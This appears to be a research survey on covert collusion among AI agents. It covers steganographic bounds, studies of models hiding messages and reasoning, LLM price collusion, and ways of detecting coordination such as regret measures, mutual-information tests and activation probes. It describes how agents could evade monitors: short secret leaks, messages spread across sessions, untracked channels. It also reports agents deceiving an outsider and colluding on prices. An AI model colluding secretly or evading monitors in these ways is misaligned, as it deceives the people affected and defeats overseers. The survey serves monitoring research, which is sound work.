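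Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, described the reviewer's position with a story about a prison. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through messages that the warden reads, and if the warden finds any sign of a code, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption would not help them, because the warden would see that they were hiding something. They therefore have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent, which is called steganography.

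Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let *P<sub>C</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text *x*, and *P<sub>S</sub>*(*x*) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The warden sees *x* and has to decide which kind of sender wrote it. Cachin measured the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two distributions:

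*D* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P<sub>C</sub>*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> [*P<sub>C</sub>*(*x*) / *P<sub>S</sub>*(*x*)].

*D* is the average evidence, in bits, that one innocent text gives that it is innocent. Suppose an innocent sender uses each of two greetings half the time, while a sender who is hiding something uses one of them 56% of the time. Then *D* is about 0.01 bits.

The divergence limits every possible test. Let *f* again be the false-alarm rate and *d* the detection rate. Reducing a text to a verdict of "innocent" or "guilty" cannot add evidence, so the divergence between the verdicts is at most the divergence between the texts:

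*f* log<sub>2</sub>(*f*/*d*) + (1 − *f*) log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*)] ≤ *D*.

If the warden never accuses an innocent sender, *f* is 0 and the formula reduces to *d* ≤ 1 − 2<sup>−*D*</sup>. With *D* = 0.01, the warden catches at most 0.7% of hidden messages.

If *D* is zero, the two distributions are identical. Both kinds of sender are then equally likely to produce any given text, so *d* must equal *f*. A warden who flags 5% of innocent messages will also flag 5% of guilty ones, which is no better than picking messages at random. Neither more computing power nor more messages would help. The warden would need evidence from outside the text, such as what Alice and Bob do afterwards.

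### How many messages a test needs

When the divergence is small but not zero, the warden can collect messages. If they are independent, their divergences add up, so *n* messages give *nD* bits. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, the left side of the formula is about 3.8 bits, so the warden needs at least 3.8/*D* messages. That is about 380 messages if *D* is 0.01 and 3,800 if it is 0.001.

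This is a minimum. The best possible test would need about twice as many messages, or 780 for *D* = 0.01, according to the usual bell-curve approximation. An operator who runs many agents would also want a false-alarm rate far below 5%, for the same base-rate reason as an app store. Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 would raise the requirement to about 2,100 messages.

Sending the location took only 18 messages. At *D* = 0.01, they would give the warden 0.18 bits of evidence in total, and a warden who accepted no false alarms would have at most a 12% chance of catching the sender. A single theft of a short secret can therefore finish long before any test of the text could detect it. Agents that communicated secretly for months would give the warden a much better chance of catching them.

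These figures overstate what a real warden could detect, because they are calculated for one who knows both distributions exactly. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) that nobody can know the innocent distribution when the text is a language model's reasoning. They propose a different measure, the "steganographic gap", which compares how useful a text is to a reader who can decode it and to one who can't.

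### What language models have been shown to hide

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion as two or more agents using steganography to hide the nature of their interaction from oversight. It reports that the leading models of the time were getting better at this, and that monitoring and paraphrasing had limited effect as countermeasures. In the same year, Mathew and colleagues showed that hidden messages can emerge when developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for behaviour that a monitor does not flag.

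*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares two skills. One is passing on a hidden message the model has been given. The other is hidden reasoning, where the model works through a problem step by step in text that appears to be about something else. The paper tests both skills using examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning and direct training on worked answers. Models learned to pass messages by all three methods. In one reinforcement learning run, a model reached near-perfect accuracy at messaging within about a hundred training steps. At hidden reasoning it was still only 69% accurate after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%. With direct training, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging where models learned it at all.

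The exception was when the visible task involved many arbitrary choices. In that case, models learned hidden reasoning by all three methods. Given only a description and examples, GPT-5.5, one of the nine models tested, solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any written steps. This fits the count of bits, since arbitrary choices leave room in a text for hidden information. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. However, an agent could leak a customer's address just by hiding it in text, which is easier than hidden reasoning.

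A sender also needs a receiver that can read the message. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the two roles separately in 7,200 texts from three current small models. The sender and receiver shared a rule for hiding the message, which gave them a large advantage over agents that would have to agree on one themselves. Messages still often failed to get through. In 168 cases, a simple program could reconstruct the message from the text but the receiving model could not.

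The receivers also differed in how many messages they could recover. On one set of 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts, and it tended to apply the rules in ways the instructions did not specify. On a separate sample of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the message, so it had failed mostly because it did not know how the sender had interpreted the rule.

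Even Gemini did not always read the hidden message exactly. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the message, Gemini returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It seems to have been correcting apparent spelling mistakes, which would help with ordinary words but could corrupt a location or a password.

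### Do capacity, reliability and motive limit the threat?

One objection is that hidden messages are a poor way for agents to do serious harm. At 4 bits per message, a one-megabyte photograph would take two million messages. If the receiver misread 5% of messages, all 18 parts of the location would arrive intact only about 40% of the time, and the sender would have to repeat itself. Agents that negotiated a code first would risk having a reviewer read the negotiation. Agents would also need a reason to send hidden messages in the first place.

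The reply is convincing for large files, but many useful secrets are small. At 4 hidden bits per message, a credit card number in Soundcomber's 16-byte format would need 32 messages. A signal to start a plan the agents already know could be a single bit. Capacity also grows with the number of agents. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board in July 2026 had sent one such message, they could have passed 600 characters of text.

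How reliably agents can read each other's hidden messages depends heavily on the pair of models. Tailor and colleagues' results suggest that if a company ran its agents on different models, they would find these messages harder to read, although the sample included only three models. Agents that share a model may need less explanation to understand each other, as METR suspected of the agents on the message board.

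Motive is currently the most important of the three limits and the least reliable. The agents on the board made little effort to hide from people, and Schulz and colleagues suggest that current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning. But a developer could create that pressure by accident, by penalising a model whenever a monitor flags what it writes. An agent trained this way could learn to hide its messages because doing so earned a higher reward, without first forming a plan to deceive.

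### Channels missing from the graph

Agents do not need to disguise their messages when they use a channel that the tracker does not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly in their package repository, and a tracker would have missed those messages just as TaintDroid missed the covert channels on phones.

Adding the repository to the list of tracked channels would have exposed the whole exchange. A better reader, the remedy for hidden messages, would not have helped an operator who did not know that the repository held messages. Lampson's doubt about whether anyone can list every channel also applies to agents, and some possible channels are quite remote. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, made sure that the model's developer would not train on their agents' queries, because one agent's text might in theory have influenced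 a later version of the model that another agent used. They leave open whether this is a realistic concern.

### Prices that rise without a message

Pricing software gives the clearest evidence of coordination without messages. Shops and airlines can see what their competitors charge, and their pricing software needs to react to those prices. Economists have worried for years that such programs might keep prices high without any agreement between the companies using them.

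The experiments mostly use a market in which every seller names a price in each period, and customers favour cheaper sellers but do not all choose the cheapest. At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. Researchers then measure where profits fall between the two:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

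A value of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a monopolist.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Two sellers each used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. Here the actions were 15 possible prices and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* in situation *s* and earning profit π, a seller updated one entry:

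*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)].

The new value combines the old estimate with the latest evidence, which is the profit just earned plus the best value available in the next situation, *s′*. The learning rate α sets how quickly the seller revises its estimates, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The sellers first tried prices at random, then gradually settled on those that had proved profitable.

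Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of settings. Average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9, though nobody had told the programs to cooperate and they could not send messages. If one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices, and both then gradually returned to the old level. When the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, their profits stayed close to the competitive level.

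The punishment matters to economists because high prices alone do not prove collusion. Two badly designed programs might charge too much because they have failed to learn anything better. Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. This definition is still looser than the one for apps, which requires a known form of communication. A practical objection to their result is that, at a typical setting, the sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, and few companies would wait that long.

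### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own notes and up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being a program. In 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, the agents soon charged more than the competitive price.

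The two versions differed by only a few lines. One repeated that profit was the goal, and it led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to substantially lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. A reviewer would not read either instruction as an invitation to fix prices. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

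They also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. In 3,024 cases they returned a run to an earlier point, replaced the plans in the agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Inserting plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices, so the content of the notes mattered, not just the interruption. The effect was small, but it came from the agent's own notes, which the other seller never saw.

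*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends heavily on how a company sets up its agents. The study used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of 28 pairings of standard learning programs, 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Language models that chose a price every period from the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Those that saw a summary of their own past profits and set a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Because the two setups differed in several ways, the comparison does not prove that seeing the competitor's prices made the difference, but it means that an auditor cannot predict the outcome from the model and the instructions alone.

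### The same model opens at the same price

Most of these studies gave every seller the same program. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) asks whether collusion would survive the variety of real markets, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four models. Lee used the cheapest model from each company, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, and ran 11 different mixtures 20 times each for 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. These are the results when all four sellers used the same model, with opening prices averaged over every mixture:

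| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 |

(GPT's negative score does not mean fierce competition. Its prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.)

All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, before any of them had seen a competitor's price. In a market with four Gemini sellers, four supposedly independent companies therefore opened at the same price without exchanging any information. A data-flow graph would show no link between them, because the common cause was the model's training.

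*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of agreement using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a choice that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. A focal point need not be a good choice. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and each earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, yet the agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

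Mixing models did not reliably lower Δ. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest Δ, at 0.92, while markets with one seller of each model averaged 0.02. Δ averaged 0.31 across all mixtures and 0.40 when every seller used the same model, but this difference could easily be due to chance. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, none differed significantly from its component models.

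It is also doubtful that all of these markets were collusive in Calvano and colleagues' sense. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their prices only about one time in five when a competitor had just undercut them. The high prices at that stage seem to result more from inertia than from punishment. Customers pay the same either way, but an investigator looking for retaliation would find little.

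### What a tracker would record in these markets

Apart from the opening prices, each seller's price depended on earlier prices, including competitors', and a tracker could record that dependence. But the prices were public, so they had no sensitive label, and reading them is part of ordinary competition. A rule that flagged every seller whose price depended on a competitor's would flag almost any shop. Vaid's agents, which copied their teammates' cheating, pose a similar problem because they used the shared file as the operator intended.

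The limits on hidden messages do little to prevent this kind of coordination, because the sellers needed no code, receiver or intent to conceal anything. Each one was trying to maximise its own profit, as instructed. There is less evidence from real markets than from experiments, but Lee cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

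Reading agents' reasoning may not be enough to detect coordination either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' written explanations of their pricing with the factors that statistically predicted their prices. With three sellers, GPT-5 described most accurately which competitors it was responding to, yet it still kept prices above the competitive level. This was a fairly easy test of accuracy, because three sellers have only six possible links between them. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. Their results suggest it can still help, because the model that colluded most also reported its cooperative intentions accurately, and a person reading its reasoning could have seen them.

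## How can coordination be detected when the tracked flows look normal?

An operator whose data-flow graph looks normal can still examine what the agents achieved, how their behaviour varies together over many runs, and what happens inside the models while they write. Judging outcomes requires some idea of what honest agents would have achieved. Statistical analysis of the agents' behaviour requires logs of many similar runs, but no access to the models. Only whoever runs the models can see their internal activity. An analyst who can also rerun the agents can change one thing at a time and check whether the coordination persists.

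### Measuring what a group gains

In the pricing experiments, economists could calculate the competitive price, so they could recognise excessive profits without finding a message. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that are supposed to cooperate. In one setting, agents act for software engineers who have to divide up tickets, or small programming jobs. Each agent has information on its own engineer's skills and free hours. The agents discuss the tickets for several rounds, and then each claims one. A formula scores the result, adding points for finished and urgent work and deducting points for effort and duplicate claims.

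Because the formula is known, the researchers can calculate the best possible total. The group's regret is the gap between that total and the total it achieved. The researchers can also calculate what would have happened if a single agent had chosen differently.

Suppose agents A and B are colluding, C is an outsider, and there are four tickets. This table shows, with invented numbers, the points each agent would earn for each ticket. A ticket is worth nothing to an agent once another agent has claimed it.

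| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The best total is 24, with A on ticket 1, B on ticket 3 and C on ticket 2. But A and B agree in private that A will take ticket 2 and B will take ticket 1, and they tell C that ticket 3 is gone. C believes them and takes ticket 4. The total is 8 + 7 + 3 = 18, so the group's regret is 6. A and B earn 15 points between them, up from 12.

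An agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. A and B could not have gained any points, so their regret is 0. C earned 3 points but could have earned 5 on ticket 3, so its regret is 2. Nakamura and colleagues define the coalition advantage as the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, which here is 2 − 0 = 2.

The coalition advantage reflects the lie to C, but not A and B taking the best tickets. If C had noticed that ticket 3 was free, C would have had no regret and the advantage would have been zero, but A and B would still have had their 15 points and the group would still have been 4 points short of the best total. The group's regret can also miss collusion. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies could usually favour themselves while the group's regret stayed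 about the same as an honest team's.

### When actions and messages disagree

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two randomly chosen agents in a team a private channel. The researchers either left collusion out of the agents' instructions or told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They compared both versions with the same team without a private channel, and had GPT-5.4 rate the collusion in the messages from 0 to 5.

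| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

An increase in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce an increase in about half of them if the channel had no effect. Without an instruction to collude, the average increase in advantage was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which includes zero. The experiment therefore did not establish that a private channel changes what agents do. The judge's ratings rose by 0.51 on average, which is hard to attribute to chance.

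It is less clear that the higher ratings indicate collusion. In Nakamura and colleagues' example of uninstructed collusion, one agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might. A second channel also gives the pair more room for ordinary planning, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of secrecy.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct proposals, and its rating did not change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more, was more willing to coordinate and received a higher rating. Claude Opus 4.6 gained little advantage in any of the three settings, even when told to collude, and larger models generally gained less than smaller ones.

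With GPT-4.1 mini, the actions changed more than the messages. Over 50 paired runs without an instruction to collude, the model's coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30), but the judge's rating rose by 0.13. The researchers tested this model for longer because it had already shown a large gain, so the result needs to be replicated.

Kimi K2's agents, by contrast, planned to collude but gained little from it. Even when the colluders could choose first, they did not take the better tickets available. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". In some set-ups, colluders even hurt themselves when they tried to persuade outsiders by claiming authority or offering favours. Their own regret rose to more than 2.5 times its usual level because they both went for the same ticket.

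Across the 19 models, the change in advantage did not correlate significantly with the change in the judge's rating. An auditor could therefore miss a gain in advantage by reading only the messages, and would miss a failed attempt to coordinate by checking only the outcomes.

Both checks also rely on information an operator may not have. The researchers knew which two agents shared the channel, and they had an exact formula for success. The company whose agents publish help articles has no formula for the best possible set of articles. It could count resolved complaints, but a leaked address would not change that number.

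### Looking for dependence over many runs

If nobody can calculate the best outcome, an analyst can check whether one agent's output predicts what another agent does. Suppose supplier A opens its messages with either "Hello" or "Hi", and supplier B's bids are either high or low. In 100 invented rounds, the combinations are:

| | B bids high | B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "Hello" | 40 | 10 |
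| A writes "Hi" | 10 | 40 |

No single greeting looks suspicious, but the greeting predicts the bid 80% of the time. Mutual information measures this dependence in bits:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

*X* is the greeting and *Y* is the bid. If they were independent, each cell would contain about 25 rounds and the mutual information would be close to zero, but with these numbers it is 0.28 bits. The analyst can calculate this without knowing the code or understanding why a greeting should matter.

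A small sample can show some dependence by chance, and suppliers may all raise their bids when materials become more expensive. To account for both possibilities, the analyst can shuffle identities, pairing A's greetings with the bids that other suppliers made in the same rounds. Suppose these wrong pairings match in 50 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The real pairing matches in 80, which is (80 − 50)/5 = 6 standard deviations above the average. A rise in costs that affected every supplier equally would also appear in the shuffled pairs, so it could not explain the difference.

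*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) builds a detector around these two tests for agents that belong to different organisations, where no monitor can look inside every model. The detector also checks for unusual wording, message timing and patterns of tool calls, and combines all five signals into one score, with a threshold set from runs known to be honest. Ghanem proposes testing it against agents that keep changing their code to lower the score, since colluders have no reason to keep using a code the monitor can already detect.

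Ghanem's paper does not measure how well this works. It labels every number in its results tables as an illustrative placeholder that real experiments must replace.

*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) presents an earlier detector that also uses mutual information. According to Ghanem, its tests cover only a fixed family of codes and agents without tools. Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that the detector could still detect agents that switched to signalling through tool calls.

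Shuffling identities works best when the agents have the same job. The company's support agent and web agent do different work, so swapping their names would change the statistics even if both were honest. The analyst would need to compare each agent with others in the same role.

The tests can also miss coordination that never varies. All of Lee's Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00. Because the price is constant, the mutual information between two sellers' opening prices is zero, and shuffling their names changes nothing. Comparing the price with the competitive level would expose the problem.

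### A limit on what outside observers can detect

Ghanem also derives a limit for any test that relies only on visible behaviour. It uses the divergence between honest and colluding behaviour, the quantity in Cachin's bound. If ε is that divergence, measured with natural logarithms, and α is the false-alarm rate, then

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005, the second term is √0.0025 = 0.05, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch at most 6% of colluding groups. If the monitor saw only a quarter of the colluders' messages, ε would fall to a quarter under Ghanem's assumptions, and the limit would be 3.5%.

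As with Cachin's bound, the limit loosens as the monitor collects more messages, so colluders have a reason to spread their messages over several sessions if the monitor starts afresh with each session. Ghanem suggests linking each agent's records across sessions, but this requires stable identities, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could post under any name.

### Probes inside the model

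Reading the agents' conversation is often not enough to detect coordination. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that even monitors that read whole public conversations missed many of the exchanges by which colluding agents first identified each other. Whoever runs the models can also examine their activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text.

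A probe is a small classifier that takes an agent's activations, the numbers its model computes internally, as input. Researchers record activations from agents known to be colluding and from honest ones, then find the direction *d* that best separates the two groups. For a new agent with activations *z*, the score is *s* = *z* · *d*. A higher score means that the agent's activations more closely resemble a colluder's.

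In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) combine the scores of all the agents in a group. One of their rules takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, on the assumption that two of the four agents are colluding. For scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the first rule gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9.

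The researchers trained their probes on the main part of a benchmark called NARCBench, in which a committee of four agents votes on a decision. In the colluding runs, two of the agents first agree in private to push for a particular option. The researchers then tested the probes in other settings without retraining them. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

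| Setting | What the colluders do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committees in fields not used for training | Steer a vote | AUROC 1.00 for all four models |
| Blackjack | Hide the card count in table talk | AUROC 0.99–1.00 with the best rule for each model |
| Six other kinds of task | Sabotage code, manipulate a share price and so on | Well above chance, but 38% caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Mutual review, with no instruction to collude | Approve work they could not check | AUROC 0.49–0.73 |

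The blackjack result is impressive because the collusion was hard to detect from the text. Even when given examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs by reading the conversation.

The 38% comes from the best rule on one model, Llama 3.1 70B. That test had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%. A "1% false-alarm rate" therefore means the rule flagged none of the 36, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on thousands of honest groups.

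The last test, in which the agents were not told to collude, is closest to what an operator might face. Two agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues are unsure whether the agents colluded on purpose or just showed poor judgement, so unreliable labels may explain some of the weak result.

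### Did the probes detect the instruction to collude?

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, noticed that every colluder in the committee test had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, regardless of whether the agent decided to follow it.

To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman reused the 50 committee scenarios and added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. The refusers' prompt had one extra sentence saying that they had decided not to take part. The researchers also scored each group before the vote. After the vote, a rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 without using any activations.

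A probe trained in the published way told colluders from refusers about as well as guessing would (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no instruction.

One remedy is to train a probe with refusers among the honest examples. This probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), and before the vote it caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But it evidently relied heavily on the instruction, or on the sentence saying that the agent had refused. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and rescored the same replies, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, with two other models and on a code-review task.

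Removing the instruction also gives the probe a kind of text it was not trained on, which could itself lower the score. Mohsin and Rahman therefore tested the same probe on groups whose colluders had received the instruction but did not act on it. It flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of the groups whose colluders did act. The score depends partly on the agents' behaviour, but receiving the instruction can be enough to trigger an alarm.

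A probe that recognises an instruction can still be useful when an attacker has slipped one into a web page or a customer's complaint, because the operator may not know it is there. The probe would alert the operator to the instruction but would not show whether the agent intends to obey it.

### What remains without the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents the same instruction to collude and let them choose whether to follow it. They counted 1,802 agents that joined in and 560 that refused. A probe trained to separate these two groups cannot rely on the instruction, because both groups received it.

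| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the agent's decision. But the 45% comes from the best of several versions of the free-choice probe, and more training examples did not improve it. Its worst false alarms were honest agents that had agreed on something in private. If one group in 10,000 colluded, as in the earlier example for apps, only about one alarm in 220 would be correct.

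In another test, the researchers trained the goal into the model instead of giving it as an instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated. All the agents then received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the agents with the implanted goal voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and the others never did.

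The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from the honest fine-tuned ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe reached 0.93. Both also worked on messages that agents wrote before anyone had publicly argued for the colluders' option. So neither probe depends entirely on an instruction in the prompt.

But neither probe was ready to use as an alarm. At the threshold set on the earlier data, the first flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest fine-tuning and 28% of those with the original model. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. Mohsin and Rahman point out that the probes may be responding to the style of the colluders' replies, which the model could have learned in training along with the goal.

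Evidence on agents that begin to collude by themselves is still weak. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes from the researchers whose mutual-review set-up Rose and colleagues had followed. The probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their plan openly. In Rose and colleagues' version, however, a language model found openly stated reasons to collude in only 2 of the 229 colluding rounds. An operator can't assume that agents will reveal their plans in their messages, or that a probe will detect the plans they don't reveal.

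Probes also require access to a model's activations, which many companies lack. A company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot read them, and neither can the operator of a marketplace where other firms' agents trade.

### Changing one thing and running the agents again

Marforio and colleagues proposed running apps alone and then in pairs to see whether their behaviour changed. This is easier with agents, because an operator can start fresh copies and give them the same task repeatedly. Nakamura and colleagues similarly ran each team with and without a private channel. If the results differ over enough matched runs, the channel caused the difference. But the agents may have used it for honest planning, so it would be better to compare the private channel with a second one that everyone can read.

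The operator can also expose a private channel. In 40 pairs of runs, Nakamura and colleagues told two GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude, and in half of the runs a monitor posted any suspicious private messages on the public board. The average coalition advantage was 3.80 without the monitor and 0.42 with it. The colluders evidently benefited from keeping their plans private, although the posts may also have helped the outsiders choose better tickets.

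Another test is to replace one of the suspects with a stranger, an agent with the same tools and task but none of the suspect's memory. If supplier A's greetings predicted supplier B's bids but don't predict the stranger's, A and B had probably developed a code. If the greetings predict the stranger's bids too, the cause may be something the stranger has in common with B. A new copy of B's model is a poor choice of stranger because it may interpret hints the same way. A different model is better, since Tailor and colleagues found that models vary widely in which hidden messages they can read.

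A drop in performance after such a replacement doesn't prove collusion. The notes agent may know useful things about past faults, so a new agent without that knowledge would work less well with the support agent even if the original pair hadn't colluded. The operator could give the new agent the original's legitimate notes, but they might contain a hidden code. To help tell the difference, the operator could also replace an agent that nobody suspects and compare the two drops.

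Rewording messages tests whether agents communicate through their choice of words. Another model paraphrases each message before passing it on. If two suspected agents can no longer coordinate but the group does its ordinary work as well as before, the original wording probably carried a signal. If they still coordinate, they may be using something that survives rewording, such as which facts they mention or when they send a message. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2025) reports that paraphrasing did not fully prevent hidden communication in its experiments. Rewording would have no effect on sellers that coordinate by watching each other's prices. To test for that kind of coordination, an analyst can force one seller to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate.

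Researchers with access to the model can change its activations directly. Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while they were writing, and the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction left it at 43%. The model therefore uses whatever this direction represents when it colludes. But adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, even when the researchers added so much that the text became garbled, so the direction alone is not enough to cause collusion.

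All these comparisons need many runs, because agents' choices vary even when nothing has changed. In the longer test of GPT-4.1 mini, the average effect of the private channel was only 0.29 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. By the usual formula, an operator would need about 75 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive. That is practical for a task that takes minutes, but much less so for a project that keeps hundreds of agents busy for days.
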